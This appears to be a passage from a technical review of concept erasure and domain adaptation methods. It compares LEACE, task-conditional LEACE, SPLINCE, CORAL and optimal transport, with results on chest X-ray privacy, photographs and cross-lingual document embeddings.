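*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He et al.) applies the idea of matching within task labels to privacy. Suppose a hospital shares representations of chest X-rays so that others can train models to detect a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. The hospital wants to hide whether a patient has a chest tube, because the tube reveals past treatment. But doctors use these tubes to treat pneumothorax, so the diagnosis is a strong clue that the patient has one.

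He and colleagues use "imputation" to mean guessing the concept from the task label, and "conditional leakage" to mean any further information about the concept in the representation. An edit can reduce conditional leakage, but it cannot stop someone who knows the task label, such as a diagnosis, from guessing the concept.

Let Y be the task label and Z the concept, each 0 or 1. Their association is

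$$\beta=P(Y=1\mid Z=1)-P(Y=1\mid Z=0)$$

The association β is the difference between the rate of Y when Z is present and the rate when Z is absent. Someone who knows only Y can predict Z with an AUROC of (1 + |β|)/2, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the X-ray data, 88% of images with a tube show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of images without a tube. β is therefore 0.77, and the diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUROC of 0.886.

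If the representation contains no information about the concept Z beyond what the task label Y provides, no probe can predict Z with a higher AUROC than Y alone achieves. A higher AUROC therefore proves conditional leakage, but a lower one does not rule it out. The conditional AUROC is a direct test, which measures how well a probe ranks inputs by the concept when comparing only inputs with the same task label.

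### Two kinds of erasure that conflict

LEACE makes the concept groups' means equal over all inputs, which He and colleagues call global guardedness. Task-conditional guardedness requires equal means among inputs with the same task label. If the task and the concept are associated, an edit can satisfy both conditions only by removing everything a linear probe could use to predict the task label.

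To prove this, assume task-conditional guardedness, so that inputs with label Y = 0 have mean m₀ in both concept groups, and inputs with label Y = 1 have mean m₁ in both. Let q_z be the share of concept group z with Y = 1. The group's overall mean is (1 − q_z)m₀ + q_z m₁, so the two groups' means differ by

$$(q_1-q_0)(m_1-m_0)=\beta\,(m_1-m_0)$$

The overall means are equal only if this product is zero, so either the association β is zero or the task means m₀ and m₁ are equal. If the task means are equal, no linear probe can beat a constant guess at the task. In the example with values 0 and 2, the association has size 0.8 and the task means differ by 2, so the group means differ by 1.6.

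Matching whole distributions does not resolve the conflict. He and colleagues prove that if a representation is independent of an associated concept but contains information about the task, it must also contain information about the concept among inputs with the same task label. The proof is the same, with probabilities in place of means. Suppose the representation falls in some region with probability h₀ when Y = 0 and h₁ when Y = 1, regardless of the concept. The two concept groups then fall in that region with probabilities that differ by β(h₁ − h₀). Independence requires this difference to be zero for every region, so h₀ = h₁ everywhere and the representation contains no information about the task.

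Perfectly erasing a concept Z can leave conditional leakage even when Z is unrelated to the task label Y. Suppose Y and Z are independent coin flips and the representation records only whether they agree. The representation is independent of Z, but anyone who also knows Y can work out Z exactly.

### Task-conditional LEACE

The covariance that LEACE removes has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z\mid Y)\big]+\mathrm{Cov}(Y,Z)\,(m_1-m_0)$$

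Here m₀ and m₁ are the mean representations for the two task labels. The first part is the average difference between concept groups within a task label. The second part points from one task mean to the other and grows with the association between concept and task. When that association is strong, LEACE therefore deletes a direction that lies partly along the one a linear classifier needs for the task.

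He and colleagues propose task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), which leaves the second part unchanged. It computes the covariance between the representation and the concept separately for Y = 0 and Y = 1, then removes both directions the way LEACE removes its single direction. This is the smallest affine edit, in mean squared change, that equalises the concept means within each task label.

Fitting TC-LEACE requires the concept and task labels for every example, but the same map then applies to every new input without labels. In the example with values 0 and 2, inputs with the same task label are already identical, so TC-LEACE changes nothing.

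TC-LEACE leaves the association between task and concept in place by design. That suits the hospital, which has already agreed to share information about the diagnosis. It may not suit an employer whose past hiring decisions were discriminatory, because the association in its hiring records is part of what it wants to remove.

### Tests on X-rays

He and colleagues tested both edits on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand, using representations from RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays. They trained probes for the diagnosis, and separate probes that played the part of an attacker looking for chest tubes. All the results are AUROCs on new patients:

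| What the probe predicts | No edit | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural probe | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, over all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, linear probe only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

After LEACE, the attacker still reached an AUROC of 0.771 among patients with the same diagnosis, so the representation still added information beyond the diagnosis. A hospital that compared only AUROCs over all patients would miss this, because the attacker's 0.804 was below the 0.886 that the diagnosis alone provides.

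TC-LEACE recovered 76% of the accuracy that the linear probe for pneumothorax lost under LEACE, with almost the same conditional leakage. TC-LEACE appears less private than LEACE when leakage is tested over all patients, but that test also includes what can be inferred about the concept from the diagnosis.

The benefit was much smaller for the neural probe, which lost only 0.021 after LEACE and 0.015 after TC-LEACE. LEACE had mostly hidden the task information from linear probes without removing it. Neither edit offers much privacy, since a neural probe could still detect the tubes.

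Comparisons between a patient with a tube and a patient without one accounted for 73% of the AUROC that the linear probe for pneumothorax lost after LEACE. In nearly all of these comparisons, the patient with the tube had a pneumothorax and the other patient did not. If a linear task score separates yes from no by an average of d in both concept groups, making the group means equal lowers the scores of patients with tubes by βd relative to patients without tubes who have the same diagnosis. A patient with both a tube and a pneumothorax then outscores a patient with neither by only (1 − β)d on average, which is 0.23d for these X-rays. The linear probe's AUROC on these pairs fell from 0.95 to 0.61 after LEACE, but only to 0.89 after TC-LEACE. Among patients without tubes, it fell from 0.89 to 0.81 after LEACE and to 0.85 after TC-LEACE.

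TC-LEACE also needs enough examples of every combination of labels. Only 170 of the X-rays show a tube without a pneumothorax, and about 100 of those were available each time He and colleagues fitted the eraser. With so few examples, the eraser left a detectable difference between the means on new patients.

He and colleagues also fitted the erasers on the same representations that the attacker would see, to separate this estimation error from the leakage that the theory predicts. After LEACE, a linear attacker given the diagnosis scored 0.564 among patients without a pneumothorax and 0.530 among those with one. The scores after TC-LEACE were 0.502 and 0.483, close to guessing.

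In the same data, subtracting the overall mean difference according to each patient's tube label caused more leakage than making no edit. This is the same operation as oracle LEACE, which can write the concept label into the representation. With representations from BiomedCLIP, a network trained on biomedical images and text, the subtraction raised a neural attacker's conditional AUROC from 0.803 to 0.946. For two other networks, the increase was about 0.07.

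### Tests on photographs

The 85 pairs of attributes in the celebrity photographs have associations ranging from zero to 0.68, with the strongest between smiling and high cheekbones. After LEACE, conditional AUROC averaged 0.860 to 0.900, depending on the vision model, and 92–97% of the original conditional leakage remained.

Linear probes lost little task performance on average, because most of the pairs are only weakly associated. He et al. measured the part of the loss that comes from comparing photographs with different concept values, where the theory predicts most of the damage. LEACE lowered the task AUROC by 0.011 to 0.014 through these comparisons, and TC-LEACE lowered it by 0.004 to 0.007.

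In the third of pairs with the strongest associations, TC-LEACE removed about two-thirds of this loss. In the weakest third, it did slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it deletes two directions instead of one. Over all 85 pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. TC-LEACE had slightly lower conditional leakage than LEACE.

A formula based on the forced shift in scores can estimate the loss from LEACE before anyone applies the method. Its only inputs are the association between concept and task and the linear probe's AUROC within each concept group. Across the 85 pairs, the formula explained 92–96% of the variation in the loss.

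### SPLINCE

Holstege and colleagues take a different approach to the same problem. Their method, SPLINCE, makes the overall concept means equal, as LEACE does, but also keeps the covariance between the representation and the task label exactly as it was. It chooses the matrix P that makes the smallest mean squared change subject to

$$P\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z)=0,\qquad P\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)=\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)$$

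For two-valued labels, SPLINCE can remove the representation's covariance with the concept and keep its covariance with the task, unless the two covariances point along the same line. The example with values 0 and 2 has only one dimension, so both covariances lie along the same line and SPLINCE has no solution.

A two-dimensional example shows how it differs from LEACE. Suppose the data have mean zero and are already whitened, the covariance with the concept points along (1, 0), and the covariance with the task is proportional to (0.8, 0.6):

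| | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|
| The point (x₁, x₂) becomes | (0, x₂) | (4x₂/3, x₂) |
| The task covariance becomes | (0, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Mean squared change | 1 | 2.8 |

LEACE keeps 36% of the squared task covariance here, while SPLINCE keeps all of it by making a larger edit. Holstege and colleagues expect the methods to differ more when the concept and the task are more strongly correlated, because the concept and task covariances then usually point in more similar directions.

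However, SPLINCE does not recover information that LEACE loses. Both outputs in the example depend only on x₂. SPLINCE amplifies x₂, which increases the signal and the noise together, so a linear classifier retrained on either output can make the same predictions. The theorem by Holstege and colleagues about projections that delete the same directions covers this case.

SPLINCE's advantage over LEACE can persist after retraining if the training penalises large weights. In the example, a classifier can produce the same score with 40% smaller weights on SPLINCE's output than on LEACE's, so the penalty suppresses the task signal less.

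Holstege and colleagues found that SPLINCE outperformed LEACE and SAL on the biographies when they retrained the classifier with such a penalty, but the advantage disappeared as they weakened the penalty. On the X-rays, He and colleagues found that retrained linear probes gave almost the same results after SPLINCE as after LEACE, differing by at most 0.009.

SPLINCE is therefore most useful when the later layers stay fixed, as they usually do in a language model. Those layers depend on a task signal of a certain size in a certain direction, and they cannot adjust if LEACE weakens it.

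SPLINCE also cannot avoid conditional leakage when the task and the concept are associated. It equalises the overall means of the concept groups and preserves the linear task signal, so the group means must differ within at least one task label.

Pont and Garth try to reduce the overlap between task and concept before erasing the concept. They measure how much harder the task becomes to predict after LEACE removes the concept, then train a transformation of the representation to reduce this interference. Across several datasets and erasers, applying the transformation before erasure raised accuracy in the combination of task and concept with the lowest accuracy by about 22 points on average, with similar leakage of the concept. This does not contradict the proofs, which do not determine how accurate a classifier must be in each combination.

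### When the association exists only in the training data

The base-rate bound depends on the population in which people use the classifier. To test SPLINCE, Holstege and colleagues made gender increasingly predictive of being a professor in the training data, but removed the association from the test data. The base rates in the test data are therefore equal, so parity need not reduce accuracy there. LEACE can still reduce it, because it deletes a direction that it computed from the training data, and that direction contains some information about the task.

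In theory, TC-LEACE handles this change better. Suppose the share of professors among men and women changes, but the biographies of male professors, female professors, other men and other women each keep the same distribution. The means that TC-LEACE equalised within each task label then stay equal. If the association disappears, β(m₁ − m₀) is zero, so the overall means also become equal and the task signal remains.

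## What has domain adaptation shown about means and distributions?

Domain adaptation means training a classifier for one dataset, the target, when only another dataset, the source, has labels. A hospital might have labelled scans from an old machine and unlabelled scans from a new one. The concept to remove is the domain, meaning which dataset an example came from. Researchers edit the representations so that the two domains look alike, then use the source labels to classify the target.

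In a benchmark of 51 adaptation tasks, matching means and covariances did better on average than exact optimal transport. One reason is label shift, where the domains contain the classes in different proportions. Then an edit that makes the two distributions identical has to put some inputs in the wrong class.

### What each method assumes

The simplest edit, mean centring, subtracts each domain's mean from its data. It works if the domains differ by a constant vector and contain the same mix of classes.

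CORAL (correlation alignment) also matches covariances. It usually starts by centring both domains. It then whitens the source data and gives them the target's covariance:

$$x\mapsto \Sigma_T^{1/2}\,\Sigma_S^{-1/2}\,x$$

This is the same edit as the Gaussian transport map if the two covariance matrices have the same principal axes. Otherwise, it produces the same covariance but moves the points further. Either way, it assumes that an affine change explains how the domains differ.

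Other methods try to match whole distributions. Some search for an edit that makes the MMD between the domains small. *SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024) tests one that fits a scale and a shift this way. Adversarial methods such as DANN (domain-adversarial neural networks) train a network to classify the source data and to keep a second network from identifying the domain, much as Zhao and Gordon did with gender. These methods assume that a classifier that works on the source will also work on the target once the domains are indistinguishable.

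Courty, Flamary and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal Transport for Domain Adaptation*, make a more explicit assumption. They suppose that some unknown map T, such as a change in lighting or a drifting sensor, turned the source distribution into the target distribution while preserving the labels:

$$P_S(y\mid x)=P_T(y\mid T(x))$$

Their method estimates the two distributions from samples and finds the optimal transport plan from the source to the target. It then moves each source point to the average of its destinations under that plan (barycentric projection) and trains a classifier on the moved points, which keep their labels. *A Riemannian Approach to Ground Metric Learning for Optimal Transport* (2024) describes a simple classifier for this step, which gives each target input the label of the nearest moved point.

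Courty and colleagues also add a penalty to keep source points of the same class together. According to *Recent Advances in Optimal Transport for Machine Learning* (2023), it discourages transport plans in which a target point receives weight from source points of different classes.

The equation rules out label shift, because if T carries the whole source distribution onto the target distribution and preserves the label probabilities at every point, each class must be as common in the target domain as in the source. The method also requires the optimal transport map to be the true one.

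### An alignment that reverses the labels

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, gave an example where perfect alignment ruins an easy classification problem. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and target inputs between 1 and 2. An input is positive if it lies between −1/2 and 3/2, so one rule classifies both domains perfectly.

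Adding 1 to every source value and subtracting 1 from every target value spreads both domains evenly between 0 and 1. But the positive inputs are in the upper half of the source and the lower half of the target. A classifier that is right about a value in one domain is therefore wrong about the same value in the other, so its error rates on the two domains always add up to 100%.

This edit only shifts means, but because the domains have the same shape, it also aligns them as optimal transport would. The example therefore counts equally against both approaches. The reflection x → 1 − x maps source to target and preserves the labels, whereas the shift x → x + 2 does not preserve them. Both maps reproduce the target distribution exactly, so unlabelled target data cannot show which one is right.

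Zhao and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the target error, which is the sum of three terms:

- the classifier's error on the source;
- a distance between the two domains' representations;
- how often the domains' correct labelling rules disagree.

Alignment reduces the second term but can increase the third, which rises from 1/2 to 1 in the example. Measuring the third term requires target labels.

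### When one class is more common in the target

Label shift causes errors even when the classes look the same in both domains. Zhao and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{err}_S+\mathrm{err}_T\;\ge\;\tfrac12\left(d_{JS}(Y_S,Y_T)-d_{JS}(Z_S,Z_T)\right)^2$$

as long as the first distance is at least as large as the second. Here d_JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The first distance compares the domains' class proportions, and the second compares their representations. Bringing the representations closer together therefore raises the minimum total error. Applying a different edit to each domain does not avoid this.

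Suppose the negative class is at −1 and the positive class at +1 in both domains. The source is balanced, while 90% of the target is positive. With perfect alignment, the bound implies that the two error rates add up to at least 7 percentage points. The base-rate bound that Zhao and Gordon proved for fairness gives at least 40 points, the difference between 90% and 50%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not always the tightest.

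The 40 points are easy to see if we keep the source classifier, which has its threshold at 0, and edit the target. Full matching must leave half of the target at each value, so it moves 40% of the target from +1 to −1, where the classifier mislabels it. A mean shift subtracts 0.8 from every target value, which puts the classes at −1.8 and 0.2, still on the correct sides of the threshold.

The advantage of the mean shift mostly disappears if the classes overlap. The last column of this table gives the target error when each class is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5:

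| Edit to the target | Negative class goes to | Positive class goes to | Error, classes at single points | Error, overlapping classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 1 | 0% | 2.3% |
| Mean shift | −1.8 | 0.2 | 0% | 31.0% |
| Mean and variance | −3 | 0.33 | 0% | 31.0% |
| Whole distribution | −1 | 1 or −1 | 40% | 40.0% |

After the mean shift, the centre of the positive class is only 0.4 standard deviations above the threshold, so about a third of the class falls below it. Matching the variance as well stretches the target data around the threshold, but no point crosses it, so the error stays the same. With overlapping classes, the error rates would also be the same if we moved the source onto the target and trained a new classifier, because the threshold would move with the data.

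Leaving the target unedited is best here only because class proportions are the sole difference between the domains. If a faulty sensor also subtracted 3 from every target value, then without an edit, the classifier would label nearly everything negative and be wrong 90% of the time. The three edits would do exactly as well as before, because each first removes the difference in means.

Zhao and colleagues looked for this effect in three digit image datasets, MNIST, USPS and SVHN, which contain the digits in different proportions. They trained DANN on four source-target pairs. Target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while source accuracy kept rising. This fits the theory, but other training problems could produce the same pattern.

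### Reweighting before matching

Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, propose a better target for alignment. Instead of making the whole distributions identical, a representation Z should have the same distribution within each class:

$$P_S(Z\mid Y=y)=P_T(Z\mid Y=y)$$

They call this condition generalized label shift. It allows the class proportions to differ between source and target, so a perfect classifier is still possible. When it holds, any classifier's source and target error rates add up to at most twice its error rate on the source class it classifies worst.

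Luo and Ren (2024) prove in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* that if class proportions differ between domains, a representation usually cannot match both the domains' whole distributions and their distributions within each class. He and colleagues use the same algebra, with the concept in place of the domain, to prove that two kinds of concept erasure conflict.

Matching within classes seems to require target labels. Tachet des Combes and colleagues avoid this by giving each source example a weight

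$$w_y=\frac{P_T(Y=y)}{P_S(Y=y)}$$

and aligning the weighted source with the target. In the two-class example, positive source examples get a weight of 1.8 and negative ones a weight of 0.2. The weighted source mean is then 0.8, the same as the target mean, so a mean shift correctly does nothing. If the sensor subtracts 3, the shift correctly adds 3 back. Once the weights are right, even an edit that only matches means can work.

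The weights can be estimated from a classifier's mistakes. Let C be a table of how often the classifier makes each prediction for each true class in the source, as shares of all source examples. Let μ contain the share of target inputs that receive each prediction. Under generalized label shift, the classifier makes the same kinds of mistakes in both domains, so

$$\mu=Cw$$

Suppose the classifier is right about 90% of each class. It then predicts "positive" for 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of target inputs. Solving the equations gives weights of 1.8 and 0.2 without any target labels. Inverting C can be unstable with little data, so Tachet des Combes and colleagues instead look for the non-negative weights that fit best, and update them after each pass through the data.

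This procedure is partly circular, because the equation holds only if the domains already match within each class. With the faulty sensor, a classifier trained on the source would classify every target input as negative, and the estimated weights would imply that the target has no positive inputs. The method relies on the representation and the weights improving together, which the theory does not guarantee.

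In experiments it usually worked. This table compares ordinary DANN with a reweighted version. In the rows marked "unbalanced", the experimenters kept only 30% of the source examples from half of the classes:

| Data | No adaptation | DANN | Reweighted DANN | Reweighted with true proportions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 77.2% | 93.2% | 94.9% | 95.3% |
| Digits, unbalanced | 75.7% | 83.2% | 92.5% | 94.5% |
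| VisDA, synthetic to real images | 48.4% | 61.9% | 63.5% | 64.2% |
| VisDA, unbalanced | 49.0% | 52.9% | 60.2% | 62.1% |
| Office-Home photographs, unbalanced | 51.3% | 51.8% | 57.6% | 60.9% |

Reweighting raised accuracy by less than two points on the original digits and VisDA but by six to nine points on the unbalanced data. On the unbalanced Office-Home photographs, ordinary DANN was hardly better than no adaptation. These figures are each run's best test accuracy during training, which a user could not identify without target labels. Reporting the best accuracy favours ordinary DANN, whose accuracy falls as training continues.

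Two further results make it likely that the mismatch in class proportions caused the harm. In 100 tasks made from random subsets of the digit classes, reweighted DANN beat ordinary DANN every time, and its lead tended to grow with the difference in proportions. On the unbalanced digits, using the true weights only for alignment raised accuracy from 83.2% to 94.4%, while using them only to train the classifier raised it to 84.5%. Tachet des Combes and colleagues observed that ordinary DANN merged classes that were too common in the target into classes that were too rare, as full matching does in the two-class example.

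Reweighting does not solve the reversed-label example. Its classes are equally common in both domains, so all the weights are 1 and the alignment is still wrong.

### Simple alignment against transport

Lalou and colleagues compared 20 methods that edit fixed features, using 51 pairs of domains from eight real datasets. Unlike many earlier studies, they chose each method's settings without target labels, as a real user would have to. Rémi Flamary, a coauthor of the benchmark, helped develop both the exact transport method and the one that uses the Gaussian map.

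| Data | No edit | CORAL | Gaussian map | Exact transport | Transport with class penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office31 photographs, 31 classes | 65% | 65% | 66% | 60% | – |
| Office-Home photographs, 65 classes | 56% | 57% | 57% | 51% | 53% |
| Digits | 54% | 62% | 64% | 61% | 62% |
| Newsgroup posts | 59% | 73% | 82% | 76% | 97% |
| Amazon reviews | 70% | 70% | 70% | 68% | 68% |
| Mushrooms | 72% | 72% | 76% | 63% | 82% |
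| Phishing websites | 91% | 92% | 91% | 84% | 89% |
| Brain signals | 55% | 62% | 61% | 47% | 52% |
| Average rank (lower is better) | 10.66 | 5.08 | 4.06 | 10.21 | 8.25 |

The Gaussian map beat exact transport on all eight datasets and had the best average rank of the 20 methods. Exact transport did worse than no edit on six of the eight. But the Gaussian map closed only about a quarter of the average gap between training on source data and training on labelled target data.

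In a test on simulated data where the appearance of the classes changed between domains, exact transport raised accuracy from 66% to 82%, as high as training on target labels. The Gaussian map and CORAL reached 76%. In another test, where only the class proportions changed, accuracy fell from 85% without an edit to 73% with the Gaussian map, 70% with CORAL and 57% with exact transport. Adding the class penalty did not help (58%), because the transport plan still has to place all of the source's weight on the target.

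Sample size, as well as label shift, helps explain exact transport's poor results on real data. A flexible map is hard to estimate from small samples, and each brain-signal domain has only 288 examples with 253 features. The choice of settings also matters. The version with the class penalty and another that spreads out the transport plan lost up to ten points when Lalou and colleagues chose the settings without target labels instead of with them.

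Part of the problem is that few ways of choosing settings without labels work. The best one in the benchmark adapts the source to the target, predicts the target labels, then adapts back and checks whether those predictions recover the known source labels. Its score correlated at 0.71 with true accuracy, while three others had correlations of 0.06 or less.

In the benchmark, matching means and covariances generally worked better than exact transport, but transport with the class penalty beat the Gaussian map by 15 points on newsgroup posts and 6 points on mushrooms. The benchmark includes no edit that only equalises means.

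The ranking of methods changes again when a neural network learns its representation while aligning the domains. On the Office-Home photographs, accuracy was 58% without alignment, 59% when the network matched covariances, 56% with MMD, 59% with DANN, and 62% with a transport method that compares features and labels together. Minimum class confusion did best, at 66%. It trains the network to avoid confusing classes in its predictions on the target, and does not align the domains. On brain signals, none of these methods improved on the unadapted network's 54%, while the Gaussian map reached 61% on fixed features.

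### Using labels to guide the transport

Some datasets have several labelled sources. *Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Scalable and Regularized Barycenter Computation* combines them into one barycentre and then transports it to the target. The method computes the barycentre by starting from random points and repeatedly moving them to reduce their total squared Wasserstein distance to the sources. It compares small random batches instead of whole datasets, which made it 2 to 50 times faster than an older algorithm.

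The method can include the labels in the cost of moving a point from (x, y) to (x′, y′):

$$\|x-x'\|^2+\beta\|y-y'\|^2$$

A larger β makes it more expensive to pair points with different labels. Two optional penalties keep the barycentre's labels unambiguous and its classes apart. The table shows the average accuracy on the target domains:

| Data | Sources only | Barycentre of features | Barycentre of features and labels |
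|---|---|---|---|
| Office31 photographs | 86.4% | 88.3% | 89.5% |
| Office-Home photographs | 76.0% | 77.6% | 78.4% |
| Brain signals (BCI-CIV-2a) | 50.3% | 57.7% | 57.7% |
| Sleep recordings (ISRUC) | 76.6% | 78.2% | 80.0% |
| Chemical plant faults (TEP) | 78.5% | 85.5% | 86.9% |

Labels improved the new method's accuracy by up to 1.9 points but made no difference on brain signals. They helped the older algorithm more on sleep recordings, raising its accuracy from 70.7%, which was worse than with no adaptation, to 78.2%. The new method needed labels less because the network that produced the features had already learned to separate the classes. The study did not test a mean shift or CORAL, so it does not show whether simpler edits would have done as well.

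The same paper also tests joint alignment for fairness, using a joint repair that moves the recorded outcomes to the barycentre along with the features. Across seven tests on tabular data, joint repair had a better average rank for prediction quality and fairness together than repairing features alone (3.14 compared with 3.64). However, on crime data, where both methods nearly eliminated the gap between the groups' average predictions, joint repair raised the squared error from 0.018 to 0.042, while repairing features alone raised it to 0.037.

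On census data with race as the protected attribute, joint repair raised accuracy from 80.8% to 83.3%, while repairing features alone lowered it to 79.9%. But joint repair can change the recorded outcomes as well as the features, which can make a classifier look more accurate by making the outcomes easier to predict. In the repaired data, the groups have similar shares of positive outcomes, so the base-rate bound no longer forces errors, but the people's real outcomes have not changed.

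### Text from different sources and languages

Researchers often pool documents from several sources or languages, then group them by topic or search for documents about the same event. A document's source can distort the results. For example, when a political scientist clusters bill summaries with senators' tweets, some clusters contain mostly bills and others mostly tweets, even when both cover the same topics.

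*The Medium Is Not the Message* uses LEACE to remove information about source or language from document embeddings. This gives the sources the same mean embedding, which removes the extra distance that the difference in means added between documents from different sources.

The first test used newspaper articles, bill summaries and executive orders, each labelled with one of 21 policy topics. Purity measures how far each cluster contains documents on a single topic. The second test used pairs of documents about the same court case, and recall@1 is the share of documents whose partner was the closest match. The paper tested ten embedding models, and these examples include some of the largest and smallest changes:

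| Test | Embedding model | Before | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purity, bills and newspapers | GIST-small | 0.380 | 0.549 |
| Purity, orders and newspapers | E5-small | 0.289 | 0.290 |
| Recall@1, US Supreme Court summaries from two websites | E5-small | 0.563 | 0.789 |
| Recall@1, Swiss court summaries in German and Italian | E5-large | 0.175 | 0.826 |
| Recall@1, Swiss court summaries in German and Italian | MiniLM | 0.003 | 0.023 |

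The Swiss summaries suit this edit especially well because the court's decisions have summaries in all three languages. The mix of content is therefore about the same in each language, and the means differ mostly because of language. If one source's texts were mostly about immigration and another's mostly about schools, equalising their means would also remove some of the difference between those topics, as in the two-class example.

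LEACE helped most when the embeddings varied a lot along a single direction, which often separated the sources or languages. The share of variance along that direction correlated at 0.79 with the improvement in recall@1. Erasers fitted to one collection did not reduce overall performance on unrelated search tasks.

Removing the source did not help with pairs of English news articles. The articles came from dozens of outlets, and LEACE had to estimate many outlets' means from only a handful of articles. The paper suggests merging similar outlets first. Removing the language did help with multilingual pairs from the same news collection. However, an earlier study by another team had mixed results using LEACE for multilingual search, perhaps because it matched short queries with documents instead of documents with each other.

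LEACE also needs to know each document's source or language when fitting the edit. Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, tested whether clusters could replace these labels. They grouped the embeddings with k-means, chose the number of clusters by how well separated they were, and gave LEACE the cluster numbers as labels. Unlike the earlier study, they fitted the edits on one set of documents and tested them on another. The table shows recall@10, the share of searches that found the partner among the ten closest documents:

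| Documents and embedding model | No edit | LEACE with clusters | LEACE with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss court summaries, E5-small | 0.492 | 0.969 | 0.969 |
| Other Swiss legal texts, E5-small | 0.784 | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| US Supreme Court summaries, E5-small | 0.626 | 0.787 | 0.800 |
| US Supreme Court summaries, MiniLM | 0.697 | 0.715 | 0.749 |

Clusters worked as well as labels on the Swiss texts because they matched the languages almost exactly. They worked much less well with MiniLM on the Supreme Court summaries, where the agreement between clusters and sources was 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With E5-small, the agreement was 0.74. Users without labels cannot check this agreement, so they may not know whether clusters will work as well as labels would.

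Kiepura and colleagues also deleted the directions in which the embeddings varied most. On the Swiss court summaries, deleting one direction raised recall@10 to 0.897, and deleting two raised it to 0.968. Two were enough because the means of three languages lie in a plane.

Search worked well even when a probe could still identify the language. After LEACE with true labels, a linear probe identified the language of the Swiss court summaries with an AUROC of only 0.577, but a neural probe reached 0.923. Deleting 22 or 23 directions lowered the neural probe's AUROC to 0.817 but also reduced recall@10 from 0.969 to 0.882. Equalising the means therefore worked better for finding the same case in another language than deleting directions, which hid more of the language but also removed more of the content.
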